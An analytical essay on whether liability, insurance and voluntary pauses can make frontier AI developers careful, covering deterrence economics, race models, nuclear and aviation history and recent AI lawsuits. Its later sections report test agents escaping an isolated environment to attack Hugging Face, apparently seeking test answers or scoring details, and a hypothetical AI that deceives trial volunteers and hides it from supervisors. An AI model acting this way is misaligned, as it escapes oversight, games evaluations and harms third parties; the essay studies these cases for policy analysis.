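Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while two to three days is the delay to the date on which AI becomes dangerous. The second delay is much shorter because most of the work leading to that date continues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that the decision did not stop the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had. Anthropic mainly gives up six weeks of help from the new model. If research ran about 5 to 7 percent slower during those 42 days, the loss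 would be two to three days.

Measures that slow the research itself do more, according to the same group's estimates.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
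| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It has a larger effect than the six-week delay because the estimate assumes that the company repeats it with every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Using the project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, or between two and three days for each day of waiting. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At the rate for the 60-day wait, Anthropic would have to hold back each new model for almost six months to delay superintelligence by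 a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85.

The exact numbers deserve caution, since the project's models badly mispredicted the speed of research only weeks earlier. The effect is small because delaying one step gains little time if people continue with the others, and this explanation does not depend on the numbers.

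The decision may still have been worthwhile even if it causes a delay of only two or three days. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal before training begins, the next model will be safer from theft, even if it is almost as capable and arrives at almost the same time. The staff who moved to alignment may also find something useful. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have been between training runs anyway, and outsiders cannot easily tell. The best evidence would be a list of what Anthropic fixed during the six weeks and an indication of whether it would have waited longer if the fixes had not been ready.

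## Economic theory: when the threat of lawsuits makes a company careful

Nobody ordered Anthropic to delay its next model. If companies often take precautions voluntarily, we have less reason to believe the premise that developers will deploy dangerous systems or fail to contain them. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker ridicules the idea that people could be smart enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it "control of the universe without testing how it works".

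Pinker relies on the good sense of engineers. A stronger version of the argument adds a financial motive. A company that expects to lose customers and face lawsuits over a dangerous product will test the product and fix its faults before release. This argument assumes only that causing harm costs a company money, not that companies are kind or governments competent.

Liability also avoids a problem with rules written in advance, which require officials to choose precautions while researchers are still working out which ones are right. LawAI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), points out that a court decides after the harm, when everyone knows more, and that the damages a company can expect to pay rise automatically with the risk. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, gives the example of BMW and Mercedes, which both won German approval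 in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, then paused the feature this year. They cited costs, but Kessler thinks they feared that courts would blame the carmaker for a crash instead of the driver. If so, fear of liability held back a product that a regulator had already approved, though the only evidence is a columnist's guess about the companies' motives.

### Sacks, Lonsdale and Marcus

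David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this argument the basis of a policy in September 2026. Amodei had just urged AI companies to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss how. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but stop asking for permission to "form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes another part of his message: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Sacks had earlier called an approval agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that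 such an agency would lead to long queues for testing and a handicap in competition with China.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, also wants AI companies to be liable and opposes heavier regulation. Brock (2026), in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, reported that Lonsdale sees the warnings about existential risk as a dangerous attempt to influence policy and thinks regulation could help a few leading companies shape the rules for everyone else. Regulation could have that effect even if lawsuits were not enough to make AI safe.

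The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but does not think this makes regulation unnecessary. He argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) that aviation has and needs both. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Marcus why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

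The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. According to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, Sacks would accept transparency rules and audits if the auditors were truly independent. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to stop a release beforehand. Aviation shows that liability and regulation can coexist, but not that liability alone would fail for AI. Whether it would fail depends on what liability needs in order to work.

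### Why paying for all the harm produces the right amount of care

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the example of a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway pays nothing, the fires are an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither its producers nor its customers. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it is not banned from causing fires, but it will prevent those that are cheap to prevent and pay for the rest.

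Economists, notably Steven Shavell, have made this precise. Suppose that a company spends x on precautions, that the chance of an accident is then p(x), and that an accident does harm H. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × H

The best level of precaution is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that level, the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that always pays for the full harm faces the same sum, so it chooses the same level out of self-interest. In this invented example, an accident does $100 million of harm:

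| Spending on precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $3 million | 3% | $3 million | $6 million |

The company spends $2 million. It does not spend a third million, because that would prevent only half a million dollars of harm.

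The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the other common rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court knew that $2 million was the right amount to spend, a negligence rule would produce the same spending, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for advanced AI. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a negligence rule requires only established safety practices, so companies have little reason to look for better ones. A company that met the standard would also owe nothing for the remaining $3.5 million of expected harm, so it would have too little reason to consider whether to build the system. Strict liability corrects both problems, and the European Union will apply it to software from 9 December.

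### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that everyone is rational and perfectly informed, that courts work as the law intends, and that there are no market failures (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Several of these assumptions look doubtful for advanced AI.

The threat of lawsuits makes a company careful enough only if the company knows how dangerous its product is. If executives believe the chance of a disaster is one in ten thousand when it is really one in a hundred, they will spend too little on safety, however strict the law is. People also tend to underinsure against rare disasters, and Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of start-ups.

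For the threat of lawsuits to work, victims have to be able to find the company responsible and win. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to enforce AI liability consistently, although LawAI replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation. Even with expert judges, some harms will never lead to a successful lawsuit. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases something harmful. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court could plausibly make it pay. In *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024), Weil also notes that courts may struggle to collect from foreign developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, and that the law shields many governments from liability.

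A company also has to receive the full benefit of its precautions. A discovery that makes AI safer is easy to copy, so the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit. Liability encourages the company to make its own systems safe, but not to consider the accidents its discovery would prevent at rival companies. Weil therefore recommends subsidies and prizes for safety research in addition to liability.

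The threat of lawsuits also works only if the company expects that nobody will rescue it. A company that expects a bailout has less to lose, and governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse after a disaster. Trout also describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company takes too little care if it mainly fears bankruptcy from poor profits, but may take too much if it mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident. An AI company racing to repay its lenders would be closer to the first case.

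### Customers and bystanders

Trout's most useful distinction is between product accidents, which harm customers, and third-party accidents, which harm people who neither bought nor use the product. Trout gives examples of both from AI:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user takes faulty advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
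| Rare, over $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that causes widespread shutdowns at the company using it | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers pay less for a product that may hurt them, so its maker loses money even if nobody sues. Some economists, including Shavell, conclude that the market can partly or wholly replace liability for product accidents. This works best when customers can see the danger or learn of it from the company's reputation. When they are unaware of it, companies tend to take too little care, and liability can help. Studies of actual products have mixed results, and in some of them stricter liability had little or no effect on safety.

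A third party harmed by a company can't respond by buying less from it, because it isn't a customer. Hugging Face was in this position when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and OpenAI's customers had no obvious reason to pay less for a chatbot afterwards. Without liability or some other rule, a company has little financial reason to prevent such harm.

This distinction considerably weakens the argument from customers. An existential catastrophe would harm everyone, and most victims would not be customers of the company responsible. Customers would have a reason to want safe AI, but one who cancels a subscription loses a useful product and barely changes the chance of extinction. Companies may therefore make chatbots polite, accurate and reliable for paying customers and still do far too little about catastrophes. Trout's example of a model still in testing is also a problem for Pinker,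 because testing a system before release does not help if it escapes during the test.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Suppose the company in the earlier table had only $15 million to lose. With no precautions, it would expect to pay 10 percent of $15 million, or $1.5 million. Spending $1 million on precautions would save it only $750,000, so it would spend nothing.

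AI companies are much richer, but the potential harm is also much larger. Take a company worth $500 billion that runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so it expects to pay at most 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The other $95 billion is an externality. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $50 billion to society but at most $2.5 billion to the company.

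A precaution that made the disaster smaller might be worth nothing to the company. Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save society an expected $90 billion, but the company would go bankrupt either way. Harm on this scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, which the company could not pay, and $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina, which it could.

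A bankrupt company also loses its future profits, but its market value already includes what investors expect those profits to be worth. Trout also mentions that money spent on safety is money the company would have lost anyway if the disaster happened, so precautions are in effect slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. With a 1 percent risk, each dollar of precaution costs the company 99 cents in expectation, a discount far too small to close the gap.

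Nobody could sue after extinction, and a permanent loss of human control would probably also end courts' power to collect damages, so the law would not deter companies from risking either outcome. Executives would still have a reason to be careful, since they would die too, and this may be the best reply available to defenders of the market. But that reason does not depend on liability, and it is weaker than it looks because many ambitious people might accept a 1 percent chance of dying in exchange for enormous wealth and influence. An executive who accepts it also imposes the same risk on about eight billion other people, who get much less in return.

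### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who thinks liability should be the main way to govern AI, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter such catastrophes. He proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, courts should also make the company pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the larger disaster.

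Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The calculation is

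0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 plaintiffs = $20 million each

Each plaintiff would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The threat is credible because the company could pay this amount, whereas it could not pay for the catastrophe.

Punitive damages face serious legal obstacles. Courts now award them only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award a high multiple of ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example, because of due process, the constitutional protection against unfair legal treatment. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change the doctrine and that legislatures could change it in advance, so that companies would know the rule before the first case. Changing it in advance would address the worry about slow courts, but it would require a new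 law.

A jury would also have to decide whether the risk was 0.02, 0.2 or 2 percent, and each step would change the award tenfold. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be erratic and suspects that companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, needs some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This seems a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the estimates any better.

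Even a near miss with extinction could lead to damages no company could pay. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a round figure close to those American regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay damages for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 160,000. Above that, the award would bankrupt it whether the risk was one in ten thousand or one in ten. A company certain of being sued would still try hard to stay below the limit, but if it couldn't, it would have no further financial reason to reduce the risk.

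Weil concedes that the remedy fails without warning shots, meaning limited accidents that reveal a larger danger. The figures in the clinical trial example work only if a company that takes this risk expects to end up in court. If no such system caused a limited accident first, no award would be large enough. If one in ten did, the company would expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion, and the award would have to rise to $20 billion to have the same effect.

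The most dangerous systems may be the least likely to give a warning. The system in the clinical trial revealed itself because it pursued a small goal clumsily. A more patient system with larger ambitions might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, as Grace and others fear. Weil doubts there are strong reasons to expect few warnings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some support for Weil's view, but they are weak evidence about systems that understand their situation better.

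Companies might also suppress the warnings. Huge damages for a near miss give them a reason to prevent near misses, and the cheapest way may be to train away the visible misbehaviour while leaving its cause in place. They might instead stop looking for problems, or settle quietly with victims. A court could reduce the danger of superficial training by awarding punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have prevented the catastrophe. The court would then need to understand what caused the misbehaviour, and AI researchers often do not understand this themselves.

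### Charging before the accident

Insurance can replace a possible future expense with a certain one now. If premiums depend on how safe a system is, the company saves money immediately by making it safer. A judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay, so the state would have to make insurance compulsory. Weil supports such a requirement. A company that could not get insurance for its system, or raise enough money from investors instead, would not be allowed to deploy it. This would be an approval process run by insurers instead of a government agency, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's reason for preferring liability.

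No private insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss either. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, has proposed compulsory state insurance instead. For each training run above a certain size, developers would pay a fee based on the expected harm. In the example above, the fee would be $100 billion. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

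Trout admits that a government could not pay out after an existential catastrophe. But the fee would still deter companies from taking risks, because they pay it whether or not the catastrophe happens, and nobody has to wait for a smaller disaster first. Economists would call it a tax on risk. Its weakness is its reliance on the survey, because AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. If their estimates for a model range from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the fees they imply differ by a factor of a hundred.

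Friedman suggests shared residual liability, under which the other leading AI companies would have to pay whatever the responsible company could not. Riskier companies would pay a larger share. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety methods with them. With five companies worth $500 billion each, the money available would rise from $500 billion to $2.5 trillion, and the industry's expected payment would rise from $5 billion to $25 billion, out of $100 billion in expected harm. This would help with disasters costing a few trillion dollars, but not with extinction, because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

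### How rivalry reduces spending on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that companies may cut safety even when they know a disaster would ruin them too. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

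A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. Cutting corners therefore pays whenever

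s − d > (1 − e) × s, or s > d/e

The leader has to cut safety in response, and the cuts continue until the leader's safety has fallen to d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1 while e stays at 0.5, the chance rises to 80 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and better information about one another's abilities can each increase the danger.

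These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race for a single prize, in which every gain in safety reduces speed. In reality, several companies can prosper at once, and some safety work makes products better. The model still counters Pinker's point about idiocy, because both teams are rational and know exactly how dangerous their systems are, and neither would survive a disaster any better than the other. Friedman quotes Elon Musk describing much the same reasoning. Musk had held back on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making *Terminator* real, then decided that they were coming anyway and that it was better to be "a participant" than a spectator.

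The model also makes Sacks's advice to the companies look harder to follow. Any company can slow down alone, but in the model a team that does so loses. An agreement could help all of them. Sacks suggested that the companies agree not to build superintelligence, but he opposed the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for discussing it. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge but favors a statutory exemption to remove the doubt.

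A lawsuit after a disaster would make no difference in this model, since the teams already get nothing if one happens, but a fee charged beforehand would reduce the risk. Suppose the winner must pay half the value of winning, multiplied by the chance that its AI causes a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader would stop cutting corners at a safety level of about 0.63 instead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 37 percent. The teams would still be racing, and the fee would have to apply to all of them.

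## The record of courts and insurers

In theory, lawsuits should make companies fairly careful about hurting their customers, but give them much less reason to be careful about hurting strangers or causing disasters too large to pay for. Several decades of experience with nuclear power, aviation and computer security have tested parts of this theory, but AI's record in court is much shorter.

### Nuclear power

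In the 1950s American companies would not build commercial reactors while they faced unlimited liability for an accident. Insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per plant, and a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large plants to buy the $60 million of private insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and capped victims' total compensation at $560 million.

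In a sense, liability had worked too well, because companies that thought they might have to pay for a disaster refused to take the risk. Defenders of the market expect AI companies to behave the same way. But the electricity companies had secure businesses to lose and were not competing to be first. AI companies are building their systems even though no comparable law caps what they might owe.

Congress later replaced most of the government's money with the industry's. If an accident anywhere in the country uses up the first layer of insurance, every reactor operator must now contribute, much as Friedman's shared residual liability would require of AI companies. The first layer is $500 million per site, and the whole pool is about $16 billion. Only one serious accident has occurred under the arrangement, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in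 claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, so the damage to the plant was a much stronger reason for care than the lawsuits.

Because liability was capped, much of the pressure for safety had to come from regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant and stations inspectors there. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators also set up an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants. An insurer that the operators own jointly uses the grades in setting premiums. Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with a compulsory policy that covers only catastrophes, ideally from one insurer owned by the leading developers. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear unless governments required it.

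Japan never capped its nuclear operators' liability, but that did not lead Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, to build a higher sea wall. In 2008 engineers working for Tepco calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. Tepco commissioned further study instead of raising the wall, and a tsunami struck the plant in 2011. The government later estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, and had to take control of the company to keep it solvent.

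### Aviation

Until 1926, Americans could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence, though they were subject to ordinary liability, which was the main constraint. The industry asked Congress for safety rules because it thought flying would never become a large business without them.

The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Liability rules, aircraft certification, pilot training and engines all changed over that period, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

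Small private planes offer a cleaner test. Lawsuits had nearly destroyed their American manufacturers by 1994, when Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. The study shows that when lawsuits make companies take more care, their customers may take less. It does not show whether liability leads to better designs, since manufacturers remain liable for new planes.

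Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder case for anyone who trusts liability to keep products safe. Boeing met the theory's conditions, with rich customers who could go elsewhere, a long-established reputation, and victims whose families would certainly sue. It still sold a plane with a flight-control system that helped cause two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The direct cost to Boeing was about $20 billion. The plane kept flying after the first crash, and regulators worldwide grounded it after the second. Regulation had failed too, since the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane and left much of that work to Boeing. But once the danger was known, only regulators could ground every plane within days.

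Aviation also keeps the study of accidents partly separate from lawsuits. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, and pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get some protection from penalties. Without such rules, people who expect a lawsuit have good reason not to disclose what went wrong.

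### Cyber insurance

Computer security is the closest of the three to AI, because a single flaw can affect thousands of companies at once and attackers keep changing their methods. Ordinary liability achieved little there, because software licences usually disclaim responsibility for flaws and people whose data leaks often cannot prove what the leak cost them. In 2019 the credit agency Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million for losing the personal data of about 147 million people, or about $4 per person.

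Semafor reports that insurers had trouble pricing hacking risks in the 2010s because they had so little history to go on, and that they lost heavily before they raised premiums and narrowed their cover. They did improve some of their customers' security habits. After a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies whose staff could log in with only a password.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts this history in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026. It credits insurers' requirements with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, but concedes that the market took about twenty years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check whether clients had the protections they claimed. An insurer that cannot tell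 careful clients from careless ones has to charge both about the same, so clients do not save money on premiums by being careful.

Lawsuits also made some mistakes harder to learn from. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the security scholars Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers usually take charge after a breach and often discourage investigators from writing down their findings, because a report might help people suing the company. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff treat this history as a warning for AI. The warning is stronger about insurers and secrecy than about liability in general, since companies never faced the full cost of their security failures and a stricter law might have worked better.

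### Chatbots and the people who use them

The best evidence that legal pressure changes AI companies comes from suits over harm to their own users. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, a start-up that offers conversations with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main claims and treated the app as a product, which made product liability claims possible. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

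In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son towards suicide. The company added parental controls the next month and began work on estimating users' ages. It has fought the case in court, arguing that Raine had misused the product. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

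OpenAI faced other pressure besides the lawsuit that month. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the company's plan to restructure, as Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) noted, and had written to its board about children's safety. They could hold up the reorganization, which OpenAI badly wanted. That power is closer to regulatory approval than to liability. Congress and the press were also paying attention. The suits probably mattered, since the changes addressed the parents' complaints and came within weeks, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

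More suits followed these changes. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing the company's description of its parental controls. The state alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The suit is unusual in naming Altman personally, which could matter because a fine on a company may barely affect the person who made the decision. Eight more states sued in October over harm to children. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), British Columbia has also sued, over a school shooting, and alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The victims of the shooting were third parties rather than users, but each could be identified, and records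 of the shooter's ChatGPT use could show how the company was involved.

The largest payment so far, which did not involve physical injury, is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors for copying their books from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 a book, and Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance covered only part of the settlement. For a fast-growing company, a penalty that seems severe when the misconduct happens can be trivial by the time a court imposes it. When Anthropic agreed to the settlement, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, so the payment was equal to at least two months' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the same sum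 would have been about eight days' revenue.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents, many of them working together. OpenAI maintains that it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

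Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test, while METR thought most of them were trying to find out how it was scored. Damage for its own sake does not seem to have been their goal. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that they got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other models or applications that its customers use. The harm was small, but it came from agents pursuing a goal by means their makers had not intended, outside the place where their makers could watch them. People worry about much more capable systems for the same reason.

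In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems, and it promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It made these promises almost three months before California sued. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states joined in demanding explanations. Embarrassment, fear of regulators, fear of lawsuits and alarm among the staff would all have pushed the company toward these safeguards.

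### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. That was only four months after the intrusion, but the case could take much longer to resolve. Californian local governments sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000 under public nuisance law, which Bonta is also using, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If OpenAI's case took as long, it would end in 2045.

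The California Attorney General's Office claims in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. It also claims that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

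The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. In other attacks since July, agents allegedly got into databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health records. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages.

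OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It had published its own report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for something "identified by every major AI lab". *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing.

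The objection is partly right. Anthropic has told investors that four of its models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of them gained administrator access and looked at someone's personal information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that Anthropic found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. But a problem that several companies share is worse for the public and excuses none of them. If commercial pressure were enough to make developers contain their systems during testing, at least one of the two leading American companies should have managed it.

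Much of the fraud claim rests on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did. A company that had promised less would have been harder to sue. If California wins mainly on that ground, the easiest response for other developers will be to say less about their safety practices, as companies learned to do after computer security breaches. The nuisance claim depends on the danger itself and would be a better precedent, though applying nuisance law to software tests is new.

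### Could the penalties deter OpenAI?

California wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

A penalty of about $400,000 would deter nothing. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and at that rate 167 researchers would use as much as the penalty in one day. Delaying the agents' tests by even a few hours for better isolation might well cost the company more.

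A court could count violations differently. In a case about pelvic implants, California's courts counted each misleading leaflet or other piece of marketing separately, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each of them once, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. OpenAI could pay that, but it would be a significant expense. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount, so the company cannot know in advance whether the penalty for 80 escapes would be negligible or a large part of a year's revenue. That uncertainty may encourage some caution, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on any particular safeguard.

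Expected penalties are even smaller when some incidents go undetected. If outsiders learned of only the 27 incidents that OpenAI disclosed, the penalty for each would have to be about three times as large to deter as effectively as penalizing all 80.

The state's other demands may matter more. It wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to end the practices and remove the nuisance. There may be little profit to recover, since the company had no obvious way to profit from an experiment that escaped from a laboratory. But an order to keep dangerous tests isolated would work even if the fine were zero, because the court could punish disobedience. Such an order would also be a form of regulation, with a judge setting safety requirements for one company, after an accident, with less technical help than a specialist agency would have.

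Compensation for the actual damage would not be a great threat either. The intrusion harmed one company for a few days, and it was frightening because of what a more capable system might have done. Ordinary damages leave out that potential harm, which Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to cover.

### Insurers leave

Most standard business policies were written before generative AI became widespread and contain no terms about it, so they probably cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI" and want to end it. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard forms for American liability insurers introduced three optional exclusions, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

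| Standard exclusion | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Injuries such as defamation only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and nobody has published how many policies now contain one. An insurance lawyer Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon.

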